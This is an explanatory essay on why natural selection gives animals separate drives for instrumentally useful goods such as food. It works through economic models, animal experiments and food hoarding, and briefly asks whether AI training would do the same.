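# Why natural selection gives animals separate drives for useful goods, and whether AI training would do the same

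## What a drive is and why its existence is a puzzle

A drive is a standing motivation to obtain a kind of good for its own sake, whether or not the agent sees what the good is for. Animals appear to have drives for food, warmth, sex and company, and perhaps for stored supplies, knowledge and rank. Natural selection, however, tends to increase only fitness, an individual's expected contribution to later generations. Food and warmth add to fitness only by helping the animal to survive and raise young. Why, then, did selection not produce animals that want only offspring? The answer also bears on artificial intelligence, because engineers shape artificial agents by gradient training, which likewise favours whatever scores well. Gradient training adjusts a neural network's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that improves its score.

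The economists Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, put the puzzle in terms of rational choice. A rational agent that liked only offspring would value food only as a means, for what it added to their number and quality. People do not behave like this. In the demographic transition, when incomes rose and birth rates fell, they gave up expected children in exchange for other things. Rayo and Robson's clearest example of a mere means is money. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham put wealth on a list of simple pleasures, but he justified including it by what money can buy, whereas the taste of food needs no such justification.

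In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described the missing animal that wants only offspring. It would eat because it had concluded that food leads to offspring, and it would give up sweets as soon as they began to do harm. It would have no interest in sex with contraception. If it knew that starving animals have no offspring, it would eat for that reason, without a separate drive to eat. People who object that it would starve are assuming that it doesn't know this. Likewise, if it knew that investigating only for specific reasons would make it miss useful facts, it would investigate more widely, without a separate drive of curiosity.

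So drives are not logically necessary, but without them the pure planner has to know the fact about food and a great many others like it. As the same Read the Sequences essay points out, humans have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries. Real animals are bounded agents, meaning their planning, memory, knowledge or lifetime is too limited for them to find the best action. The formal answers to the puzzle start from such limits.

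### A squirrel and a nut

A nut that a squirrel stores in October is an instrumentally useful good, meaning one that helps to reach many other ends. It can feed the squirrel through a cold week, fuel the pursuit of a mate or become milk for a litter. Suppose the squirrel buries the nut because it has worked out that food will be short in winter and that it must survive to have a litter in spring. Offspring are then its terminal goal, the end it wants for its own sake. The nut is an instrumental goal, which it wants only for what the nut leads to. This squirrel relies on case-by-case computation, which means that it works out in each situation whether a good would serve a further end and pursues the good only if so. It would not bury the nut in a garden where somebody fills a feeder all winter.

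A squirrel with a drive to store nuts would bury them even when this didn't help it, and it wouldn't need any idea of spring. For this squirrel, buried nuts are a proxy, something an agent pursues (or a trainer rewards) in place of the real target because the two usually go together. They go together in the forest, but the squirrel keeps burying nuts in the garden, where they no longer do.

The word "drive" has older meanings that can mislead. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, pictured drives as energy that builds up behind each behaviour until the animal performs it. Most scientists have dropped that model because it failed to explain much real behaviour, as the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins (2023) recounts in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*. Hens that have gone without dust-bathing do make up for it later, which fits the model. The psychologist Clark Hull tied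 drives to bodily deficits such as hunger and thirst. In this report, saying that an animal has a drive to store nuts does not imply that energy is building up or that its body lacks something.

Reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that deals with learning from reward, offers a simple account of how an animal could want something without a further reason. A reward function is the rule that sets how much reward an agent receives for each state or action. Singh, Lewis and colleagues stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that reward in this sense is a signal inside the animal. The squirrel's reward is therefore its brain's response to the taste of the nut, not the nut itself. If that response is built in before any learning, it is a primary reward. A reward function could in principle follow fitness directly, and Singh and colleagues give the example of a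 rule that gives a reward of one at the birth of a child and zero otherwise. Taste provides reward far sooner and far more often than such a rule would.

The squirrel also learns what leads to the taste. Its value function is its learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state. In a common family of algorithms, the learner updates this estimate after every step. It multiplies its current estimate for the state it has just entered by a discount factor, since later reward counts for less, and adds the reward it has just received. It then moves its estimate for the previous state part of the way towards that sum. Suppose the taste of a nut is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. After enough visits, a hollow one step away from the taste has a value of 1, the branch leading to the hollow has a value of 0.9, and the foot of the oak, one step further back, has a value of 0.81.

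The oak now attracts the squirrel as a secondary reward, which is something that becomes rewarding because the agent has learned that it predicts primary reward. If the nuts disappear for good, the same calculation lowers the estimates again. From outside, a secondary reward can look just like a drive, since the squirrel heads for the oak without thinking of offspring. Hull held that everything beyond the basic bodily needs becomes attractive through this kind of learning. Later psychologists rejected this view for exploration, and Singh and colleagues agree with them, treating the reward of exploring as primary.

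### Why the trait spread and what moves the animal now

"Why does the squirrel bury nuts?" can be a question about the squirrel's ancestors or about its brain. The biologist Ernst Mayr separated these two kinds of question, and in 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, divided each in two, as Nesse (2018) explains in *Tinbergen's four questions*. The proximate questions are how burying develops in a young squirrel and what mechanism produces it. The evolutionary questions are how burying arose in the squirrel's lineage and how variations in it affected fitness.

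Mayr's example was a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch for the south on the night of 25 August. On his account, it left because ancestors that did the same had reproduced successfully, and the warbler itself need not have reproduction as a goal. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, describes a rival view, with the biologist Alan Grafen as a leading defender, that organisms do have a goal, which is fitness. But this is a claim about how selection has organised the whole animal. It does not imply that the warbler thinks about fitness, or that it would stay if it learned that flying south this year would reduce its fitness.

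Taste shows how much the evolutionary explanation of a drive can differ from what the animal is trying to achieve. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, takes its central idea from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides and uses ice cream as an example. Human taste buds spread because they steered people towards sugar and fat when calories were scarce. A scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment, and people who already get too many calories still want it. The evolutionary explanation of the taste still holds, but we can't infer from it what the eater is trying to achieve. Likewise, proof that stored nuts keep squirrels alive would not show that any squirrel stores them in order to stay alive.

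### Four tests for a drive

An observer in the forest would see both squirrels bury their nuts. Four tests help to tell them apart, provided that the animal wants something and is not just reacting by reflex. Dawkins describes the usual check for a want, which is whether the animal will learn an arbitrary action to get the thing. Hens learn to peck a key for access to straw, and shorn sheep learn to operate a switch for heat.

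One test for a drive is whether the behaviour appears before the animal could have learned its use. At the Pennsylvania Hospital, newborns offered water or sugar solution for five minutes drank nearly three times as much of the sugar solution, according to *First Bites*, a review of infant feeding. Newborns have had no chance to learn what calories do, but they do have experience from before birth. Fetuses swallow more often when the fluid around them is sweet, and the mother's diet flavours that fluid. Ducklings' preference for the calls of their own species also looks inborn, but research reviewed in *Origins of Knowledge* traced it to calls that the embryo hears inside the egg. Even a preference that is inborn might not be a drive, because an animal born knowing that sweet things will feed it could use that knowledge from its first day to choose what to eat. A late start is weak evidence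 against a drive, since some drives, such as the sexual ones, mature long after birth.

Another test is whether the behaviour persists when it never brings the animal any benefit. On Hull's theory, a sweet taste should reward an animal only if it relieves a need. Sheffield, Roby and Campbell found that a sweet taste worked as a reward even with virtually no food value. *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* cites this result as evidence against the theory. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, rats on restricted food could choose between glucose solution and calorie-free saccharin. From the second five-day block onwards they preferred the saccharin, even as the experimenters raised the glucose concentration from 4 to 8 per cent. The rats in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* still preferred saccharin to cocaine when they had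 to work harder for the saccharin. *Welfare of pigs on farm* describes how sows, on the day before they give birth, root and paw at a bare floor as if building a nest, even when they have no material to build one.

However, a secondary reward also persists for a while. Singh and colleagues note that it fades unless the animal meets it together with the primary reward again, but a rat that has eaten sweet, nourishing food all its life might take a long time to unlearn the connection. Experiments on mice, which *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reviews, partly resolve this difficulty. Given equally sweet solutions, mice come to prefer sugar to a calorie-free sweetener within 48 hours, so they register the difference. When researchers silenced the nerve pathway that carries the sugar signal from the gut to the brain, the mice never developed that preference but were still as attracted to sweetness as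 before. A taste for sugar thus has an innate part and a learned part, and an experimenter can remove the learned part alone.

A more direct approach is to give the animal evidence that the good is now useless and see whether it keeps pursuing it. The standard laboratory procedure is outcome devaluation, which Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues examine in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less appealing, by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness, and returns the rat to the lever. The lever no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything from new deliveries. If the rat presses less, it was pressing to get the food. If it presses as much as before, researchers usually infer a habit, which is a response triggered by the lever itself.

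This procedure does not distinguish an animal that has a drive from one that computes. A rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants has no drive towards that food. It may be acting from habit or be confused, and a small experiment may miss a real drop in pressing. Group averages can also hide differences between individuals. In one human study that Watson and colleagues cite, about two thirds of the participants responded roughly equally for devalued and valued food, yet the group average was goal-directed. A drop in pressing does not count against a drive either, because a full stomach reduces hunger, and a rat driven by hunger then has no more reason to press than one that computes. To separate the two squirrels, an experimenter would have to remove the further end and leave the nut just as attractive, as the winter feeder does. The saccharin experiment comes close to this, since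 the rats were short of food and chose sweetness that could not feed them.

Animals can also pursue a useful goal in a way that doesn't work. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* (Watson, de Wit and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Hershberger built a "looking glass" world for hungry chicks. The food bowl retreated at twice the speed at which a chick ran towards it, and came closer at twice the speed at which the chick ran away. Most chicks kept running at the bowl despite plenty of evidence that this was useless, and lost the food. The food was worth having throughout, so the experiment shows a built-in response, rather than a want, that evidence could not change. Mistaken perception can produce similar behaviour. *The role of cognition in nesting* mentions that some birds retrieve objects near the nest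 that merely resemble eggs. A bird that reasoned perfectly might do the same if it could not tell the difference.

The remaining test is whether the motivation has its own hormonal or neural control. Hunger is the best-known example. AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, grow more active as a mouse goes without food, partly in response to the hormones leptin and ghrelin. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that silencing these neurons can make mice stop eating or starve, and *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* reports that activating them makes well-fed mice eat voraciously. Sweetness has its own control area in the cortex, the "sweet" field. *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* describes an experiment in which researchers used light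 to stimulate this field each time a mouse entered a particular chamber, and the mice came to prefer that chamber.

If a full mouse eats when its brain is made to signal that it is low on energy, that doesn't show it has a drive to eat. An animal that computed when eating was useful would also need a signal of its energy reserves, and would respond in the same way. A separate circuit is also weak evidence of a drive, because computation has its own circuits. Watson and colleagues report that in rodents, loss of function in one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, leaves actions habitual, while loss in a neighbouring part returns habits to goal-directed control. Finding no effect after removing neurons proves little too. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that destroying the AgRP neurons of newborn mice barely changes their feeding, though adult mice that lose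 the same cells starve. The newborn brain presumably develops another way to control feeding.

A single behaviour can rest on both a drive and computation. Dawkins describes how an innate liking for sweetness, together with the ability to learn, lets an animal exploit foods that none of its ancestors met. The genes specify what is rewarding and mostly leave the method to experience. The balance can also shift from moment to moment. In an experiment cited by Watson and colleagues, mice pressed the same lever for the same pellet, but by habit in one setting and guided by the outcome in another. Psychologists also distinguish instrumental behaviour, which an animal performs for what it brings, from Pavlovian responses, which a cue triggers because the animal has learned that it predicts reward. According to *Animal emotion*, in many situations, perhaps most, researchers cannot easily assign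 a response to one process or the other, and both may be at work. The two can also conflict. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* describes how Marian and Keller Breland trained animals to drop an object in return for food, but some of them later kept their paws clenched on the object and so did not get the food.

A squirrel might have a drive to store nuts and still work out where to dig and whether a rival is watching. Choosing good hiding places would be no evidence that it knows what the stored nuts are for.

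## Why evolution would reward means as well as offspring

A squirrel that wanted only offspring would have to know that stored food helps squirrels survive the winter, and where to find nuts this autumn. Stored food has helped squirrels survive for many generations, so selection can build a response to that fact into the squirrel, but each squirrel has to find out for itself where this autumn's nuts are. Several economists have asked what an animal in this position should want.

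### Inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson treat selection as an employer, called Nature, and the individual as its employee. Nature chooses what the individual will want, the individual chooses what to do, and the result is some number of offspring. Nature is a figure of speech for a process in which individuals with different wants compete over many generations, until those whose wants lead to the most offspring take over. The model describes only the end of that process.

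The best action depends on the state of the world, σ, which nobody observes directly. Evidence about σ comes from two sources. The first, s, is available to natural selection and consists of whatever has stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The second, t, is what the individual can see for itself, such as the position and strength of its prey.

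Nature could make individuals want only offspring if they knew both s and t, but Rayo and Robson reject this as unrealistic. For example, no human is born knowing that the match between her immune system and her mate's affects their children, but mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good. Nature could also reward the correct action in every possible local situation, but the list of situations would be immense, and the individual would become an automaton with no use for reasoning. Human wants respond to some local conditions, as when a cold drink is more pleasant to someone who is hot, but they are far from specifying an action for every situation.

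The remaining possibility is that the individual knows only t but has wants that depend on s. Rayo and Robson prove that such an individual can still choose exactly what it would have chosen if it had known both. Its utility function (a measure of how much it wants each outcome) must equal offspring, y, plus a term that depends only on its action and s. The proof assumes that higher readings of s and t both indicate a higher state, that a higher state makes more of each action worthwhile, that each action has diminishing returns, and that actions don't undercut one another. An individual that wanted only offspring would act on t and ignore s, so its choices would be optimal only by coincidence.

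Their simplest example is easier to follow with a squirrel that must decide how many nuts, x, to store. The best number is σ, and fitness is y = −(x − σ)², so the squirrel loses more the further it is from the best number. The readings s and t each equal σ plus an independent, normally distributed error, with variances v_s and v_t, and there is no other information. The best estimate of σ weights each reading by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

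x* = λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ = (1/v_s) / (1/v_s + 1/v_t).

A squirrel that knows only t expects to lose (x − t)² plus a constant, so if it wanted only offspring it would store t nuts. Now suppose it also dislikes departing from s, with strength k. It will minimise (x − t)² + k(x − s)², and the minimum is at x = (t + ks)/(1 + k). This equals the best choice when k/(1 + k) = λ, which means k = λ/(1 − λ). The utility function that makes the squirrel choose correctly is therefore

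U = y − (λ/(1 − λ))(x − s)².

Suppose the inherited reading has a variance of 1 and the squirrel's own reading has a variance of 4. Then λ = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the strength of the extra term is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the inherited reading is s = 10 and the squirrel's own is t = 5, a squirrel that wanted only offspring would store 5 nuts. A squirrel with the extra term minimises (x − 5)² + 4(x − 10)² and stores 9. The expected loss falls from 4, the variance of t, to 0.8, the variance of the combined estimate.

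Given what the squirrel knows, storing 9 nuts looks like a mistake, because its expected loss is 16 units higher than if it had stored 5. If it could reason about offspring, it would conclude that it was giving up some offspring because it liked having nuts, even though this liking gives it more offspring on average.

The strength of the drive depends on how precise the inherited information is compared with the individual's own. The squirrel should ignore its own reading and store s as v_s approaches zero, and it should want only offspring as v_t approaches zero. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Polar bears there are more dangerous than rivers per encounter, but hikers meet so many more rivers that rivers pose the greater danger overall. Hikers still worry more about bears. They rarely have a good reason to approach one, so an inherited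 fear can be enough to guide them. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether they should depends on what they can see.

The model assumes that the individual reasons perfectly from t. The individual's utility function still contains offspring, so it has to predict how its actions will affect them. Rayo and Robson point out that the same wants could also be written in terms of the action and the state of the world alone, since offspring depend on those two. But the individual would still need correct expectations about the state, and a real squirrel surely makes mistakes.

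### Correcting the agent's errors

Mistakes are central to the model in Samuelson and Swinkels's *Information, evolution and utility* (2006). An agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities can vary between occasions, and the agent receives a noisy signal of each. It has to turn both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other. This restriction represents the fact that no animal is born knowing how far to trust each kind of evidence.

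The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, and the act of accepting may carry a reward of its own, r. Let Δ be the true advantage of accepting, p − q, and let δ be the agent's estimate of that advantage. The agent accepts when δ + r is greater than zero. Proposition 1 of the paper states that the reward that maximises fitness satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −r] = 0.

The left-hand side is the average true advantage of accepting when the agent is exactly undecided. If that average is positive, a slightly larger reward will make the agent accept in those cases without changing its clear-cut decisions, so its success rate will rise. If the average is negative, a smaller reward will raise the success rate. The proof assumes that the true advantage never falls, on average, as the agent's estimate rises. A reward of zero is best only if accepting and rejecting are equally good, on average, when the agent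 judges them equal.

In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it perfectly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of q is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent treats both signals as accurate. If the good is food, the agent knows exactly how much a meal would help, but its estimate of how dangerous it is to go without one is random.

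Without a reward for eating, the agent is undecided when its two signals are equal. In those cases p averages 1/2 and q is 1/3, so eating would be better by 1/6 on average. With a reward r, the agent is undecided when its signal of q exceeds p by r. Since that signal cannot exceed 1, p then lies between 0 and 1 − r and averages (1 − r)/2. This average equals q, which is 1/3, when r = 1/3.

| Agent | Accepts when | Chance of success |
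|---|---|---|
| No reward for the act | p is above its signal of q | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| Reward of 1/3 for the act | p + 1/3 is above its signal of q | 85/162 ≈ 0.525 |
| Perfect knowledge of q | p is above 1/3 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |

Without the reward, the agent succeeds half the time, the same as one that always eats. The reward closes 44 per cent of the gap between that success rate and a perfectly informed agent's. It can't close the rest because it pushes the agent towards eating every time, even when eating is a bad idea.

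In this model, a drive for a good corrects the agent's error about that good, so the strength of the drive need not match the good's value. Samuelson and Swinkels note that if an animal likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it, it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship, however important courtship is.

Another example compares two options with the same average chance of success, 9/16, where rejecting either gives a chance of 1/2. One option's chance varies between 3/8 and 3/4, and the other's varies between 1/8 and 1. The agent observes each option's chance exactly, but its signal about rejecting is again noise. The best reward is 3/8 for the narrow-range option and 1/8 for the wide-range one. When the agent sees a low chance for the wide-range option, accepting is more likely to be a mistake, so selection should leave more of that decision to the agent.

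Samuelson and Swinkels use this result to explain temptation. People may judge the dangers of a hunting trip well but the risk of a future famine badly. The best reward for eating a steak is then larger when the steak is already on the table than when they still have to hunt for it. If evolution can attach only one reward to eating steak, making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten can have a similar effect.

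The other unexpected result is that only the agent's error at the point of indifference affects the best reward. Suppose the true advantage of eating averages 0.1 + 0.5δ, where δ is the agent's estimate, and δ is typically 0.4. The true advantage is then typically 0.3, so the agent overrates eating, and a designer who looked only at this typical case would discourage it. But when the agent's estimate is −0.1, the true advantage is +0.05, and the agent wrongly refuses the food. The best reward is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. It makes an agent that already overrates eating overrate it more, but this doesn't change what the agent does in the typical case, when it would have eaten anyway.

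An agent can need a correction even if its estimates for both choices are right on average. In another example, accepting and rejecting each succeed a quarter of the time on average, and the agent's estimates for each also average a quarter. But when the agent is undecided, accepting has an average chance of success of only about 0.18. Selection should therefore attach a small penalty to accepting.

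The computer scientists Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that drives compensate for gaps in an agent's predictions. They reject the view, which they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that the strength of a drive must therefore be unrelated to the value of the good. If animals tend to underestimate how good the good options are and how bad the bad ones are, the corrections will be positive for good options and negative for bad ones, so drives will follow value. The objection is sound, but Samuelson and Swinkels do not hold quite that view. In their linear example, the best reward rises with the average benefit of the option, other things being equal. Value can therefore be a rough guide to the strength of a drive, though the model gives no reason to expect the two to be proportional.

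Samuelson and Swinkels argue that improving the agent's beliefs, by giving it a better rule for reading signals, would not remove the need for rewards. In the example with q = 1/3, some rules would make the best reward zero, but any such rule would fail in a similar situation with a different value of q. Mutation can also produce a liking much more easily than it can produce knowledge. Some individuals like carrots slightly more than others, and selection can favour whatever strength of liking works best, however complicated the effect of carrots on health. To build in the reasons for eating carrots, selection would have to produce a brain that understood vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those effects influence reproduction. Trial and error is also too slow to be a useful way for an individual to learn which nutrients lead to healthy births.

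### Too few offspring to learn from

*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) argues that an animal can't replace inherited drives by learning what increases its own number of offspring, because it has too few offspring to learn from. In a population of constant size, each couple leaves two on average.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. For option B, the probabilities are reversed. An individual tries each option once and commits to the one that produced more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie. A produces more with probability 4/9 and the options tie with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and to B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

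An individual with an inherited preference for A never makes this mistake. It has 5/3 offspring on average, compared with 4/3 for one that prefers B. The experimenters average 14/9 once they have committed. Over ten generations, the small difference between 5/3 and 14/9 would roughly double the ratio of individuals with the inherited preference to experimenters. The preference in effect combines the results of a great many ancestors' trials, while an experimenter has only two.

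Food provides evidence much more often than offspring do. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) models an individual facing a two-armed bandit, a gambling problem in which the player must learn by trial which of two levers pays better. Each pull gives a rate of food consumption, which leads to a rate of producing offspring. If the individual's utility function rewards food according to its effect on offspring, the individual can try the levers alternately, keep a running total of the difference in reward, and settle on one when the difference is large enough. Given enough pulls, this rule does as well as possible. Robson also proved that any rule that does as well as possible whatever the levers pay must behave as if it contained this same utility function.

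Robson compares the arrangement to the chess program Deep Blue. No program can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so Deep Blue looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting position by the pieces left and some general features. Those scores could come from analysing many complete games. A drive for food would be like the score for a piece. An animal can't foresee how a meal will affect the number of offspring it leaves, but the drive would summarise how eating affected that number in earlier generations.

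Delay is a further problem. *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, a companion essay to *Thou Art Godshatter*, traces how a nut eaten by a male squirrel leads to a birth months later, through digestion, stored fat, a winter survived, mating and fertilisation. A squirrel that had to wait for the birth before learning to like nuts would learn far too late. A young bird can find out at once which wing movements make it lurch, but finding out which lead to more eggs would take much longer. An animal that laid thousands of eggs would have a larger sample, but it would still have to wait for the results. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* goes further, arguing that fitness plays out over a longer period than the decision-maker's own life, so organisms have to rely on substitutes that give feedback in time.

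Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's bandit model assumes what it is supposed to explain. The individual has a utility function from the start, and the model shows only that having it leads to success. The individual also needs a good memory to keep the running total, because an animal that remembered only its latest reward could switch between the levers indefinitely, even with the same utility function. So, according to Vromen, the model explains the advantage of reasoning better than the origin of wants.

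The model's demand on memory may not rule it out. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits, small European songbirds, faced a two-armed bandit (a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs) and came within 5 per cent of the highest possible payoff. But Vromen is right that the model does not show how the first rewards arose. It shows that an animal that can already learn from reward does better if food is rewarding than if only offspring are.

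### Reward came before reasoning

In the Read the Sequences essay on the animal that wants only offspring, Yudkowsky explains that animals learned from reward for millions of years before human ancestors could reason about distant consequences. Selection favoured rewards for things that came soon after the animal's behaviour and were reliably, if distantly, connected to reproduction. Sweet fruit met both conditions, and the animal only had to learn how to get more of it off the tree.

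When some animals evolved more general reasoning, they used it to get the things they already found rewarding. This took a fairly small change. Evolution works by small modifications, each of which has to survive in a living animal, so it can't redesign the whole system at once. A human engineer might have removed the old rewards, written down the facts behind them ("fatty food usually increases fitness") and given the animal the single goal of fitness. Yudkowsky compares the evolved design to the human retina, which is backwards in a way no engineer would have chosen.

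*Kludged*, a 2011 paper by the economist Ely, gives this idea some formal support. A kludge is a small adaptation that compensates for a flaw in a design without removing it. In Ely's model, kludges can accumulate and keep behaviour below the optimum for ever, even though arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring. This result shows that more time would not necessarily produce a pure fitness maximiser, although Yudkowsky speculates that another billion years of selection might.

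Korb and Brumley also think that feelings came before prediction, and they tested whether the order matters. Their simulated agents lived on a grid and repeatedly chose between two acts, each with a fixed chance of reproduction. Offspring inherited, with mutations, a reward for one of the acts and estimates of the chances. In runs where agents at first underrated that act, its average reward after 501 steps was 0.838 if rewards evolved from the start and estimates only from step 150. With the order reversed, it was 0.402. Part of this difference arose because rewards had more time to evolve when they started first. But when both began evolving at step 150, the average was 0.561, so letting estimates evolve first reduced the reward that evolved later.

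However, the simulation is weak evidence about real drives. The chances never changed during a run, so the same act was always best. Samuelson and Swinkels had set this case aside as trivial, since selection can then reward the right act. Once a reward is large enough to settle the choice every time, making it larger does not change behaviour, so its final size is a poor measure of how much correction the agents needed.

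The informational and historical explanations have much in common. Samuelson and Swinkels, like Yudkowsky, hold that an agent with a complete understanding of the world would do best if it wanted only descendants. They also hold that real animals never had that understanding, and that inherited rewards carry information the animal lacks. Robson even accepts that reward came before reasoning in evolutionary history, because the brain's reward centres are older than the enlarged frontal lobes humans use to reason.

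Rayo and Robson concede that, in their model, an individual that was given s directly and wanted only offspring would choose just as well as one with drives. Evolution's use of drives may therefore have been what they call "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of ancestry. They add that drives would have led hunter-gatherers to the best choices anyway, so selection would not have replaced them. Their model explains why drives work, but the reason animals have drives instead of inherited knowledge may be partly historical accident. Such accidents matter less on Samuelson and Swinkels's account, because in any lineage mutation would produce a liking more easily than a body of knowledge.

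The explanations make different predictions about what happens to a drive when animals become better informed. If the drive makes up for ignorance, selection should weaken it over generations once individuals can reliably judge the good for themselves. On Yudkowsky's account, animals can use their better judgement to get the old reward more effectively, and the drive may last long after reasoning could have replaced it. Comparing related species could test this. If a good is equally useful to two species, the informational models predict a weaker drive for it in the species that can judge its value better.

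The explanations also differ on how well drives served animals in the environments where they evolved. In Rayo and Robson's model, the individual does as well as one that knows both s and t. Samuelson and Swinkels expect some loss, as in the gap between 0.525 and 0.556, that no change to the reward could reduce. Yudkowsky and Ely allow for waste that a better design would have avoided even in those environments. The explanations differ, too, on agents with a different history. If Yudkowsky is right, a designer who could start afresh and write the relevant knowledge into an agent would not need to give it drives. The informational models imply that drives would still be useful if the designer knew things that the agent could neither learn nor be told.

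### Drives that outlive their usefulness

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that, for some dangers, it is an advantage for a drive to persist even after its owner learns that it is pointless. Many people remain afraid of snakes even when assured that a particular swamp has none, while few are afraid of mushrooms, which can also kill. Suppose each trip through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while a meal of poisonous mushrooms kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest very ill.

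The mushrooms are twice as dangerous on a single occasion. But a person who wrongly believes they are safe will almost always survive the first meal, fall ill and stop eating them. A person who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will learn nothing from each uneventful crossing, and has about a 63 per cent chance of dying over a thousand crossings. Where mistakes are likely to kill before they are discovered, selection should therefore produce a fear that reassurance does not remove. An animal with such a fear would keep up its behaviour even when tested by being shown that the behaviour is useless, because the evidence could be wrong and the animal could die before finding out.

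The same persistence becomes harmful when the environment changes faster than selection can respond. According to *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, even a simple beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population. Suppose the squirrel's winters turn mild and the best number of nuts to store falls from about 10 to 5, while its inherited drive still pulls it towards 10. Its own readings now correctly average 5, but it stores 9 nuts on average. The drive cut expected losses by four fifths in the old environment, but now raises them from 4 to about 16.

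Samuelson and Swinkels give the human example of an urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter. The urge made sense when famine was a serious risk, but people in rich countries now have good reason to resist it. They caution against ignoring every such urge, because a strong one is evidence that the behaviour was useful in the past or that people tend to judge such situations badly. For example, pregnant women develop a distaste for certain foods, and researchers discovered only recently that some of those foods contain toxins that can cross the placenta. Before that discovery, a woman would have been wrong to dismiss the distaste just because she knew of no reason for it.

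Contraception breaks the link between drive and fitness more completely. Sex was rewarding to ancestors who had no reliable way to separate it from reproduction, and the reward does not depend on whether conception is possible. Rayo and Robson name contraception first among the modern changes that may stop their mechanism from serving fitness. Ignorance may explain why our ancestors needed the drive, but people who use contraception usually know exactly what it does. They still have the drive because they inherited the reward itself, which does not disappear when they learn its function.

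## Food hoarding in rodents and birds

An animal that stores food spends time and energy in autumn and may get nothing back until winter or spring. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, may hide seeds in October and dig them up as much as nine months later. Other animals survive the lean season by migrating, living off body fat or hibernating. *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt’s Voles (Lasiopodomys brandtii)* notes that some steal what others have stored. Theft is the main obstacle to explaining why hoarding evolved, because a thief gets the food without spending the time and energy to store it.

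### When storing pays

Andersson and Krebs showed in 1978 that hoarders must recover their own stores more often than others do. The condition matters most for scatter-hoarders, which hide food in many separate places and can't guard it. A simple version of the argument runs as follows. Suppose that hiding a nut costs a squirrel c and that eating it in winter is worth b. The squirrel that hid the nut finds it with probability p, and any one neighbour finds it with probability q. The hoarder can expect pb − c from the nut, and each neighbour can expect qb. The hoarder does better than its neighbours only if

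p − q > c/b.

A hoarder can do better than its neighbours without eating most of what it hides. Suppose it eats 30 per cent of the nuts it hides (p = 0.3) and each of its nine neighbours eats 5 per cent (q = 0.05), so that the neighbours together eat 45 per cent. If hiding a nut takes effort worth a tenth of the nut, the hoarder does better than each neighbour, because p − q is 0.25, which is more than 0.1. But if the neighbours find the nuts as easily as the hoarder does, a squirrel that only steals will do better, however hard the winter.

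Memory gives some birds a large advantage. Jays and nutcrackers hide food in thousands of places and recover between 50 and 99 per cent of it, according to *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023). But memory may not have been necessary when hoarding first evolved. In *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, Smulders (1998) found that hoarding can spread in a group-living species without any special means of retrieval. A bird that stored food where it usually foraged might find enough of it later.

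Hoarding can bring large benefits. *Fecal DNA metabarcoding helps characterize the Canada jay's diet* estimates that 39 per cent of the food items eaten by adult Canada jays in winter had probably come from stores, and that only 6 per cent were probably fresh. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* reports that squirrels that recovered many stored seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season. The time females spent recovering food had no significant effect on whether they produced a spring litter. The squirrel evidence is correlational, so healthier squirrels may have been better at both recovering seeds and surviving.

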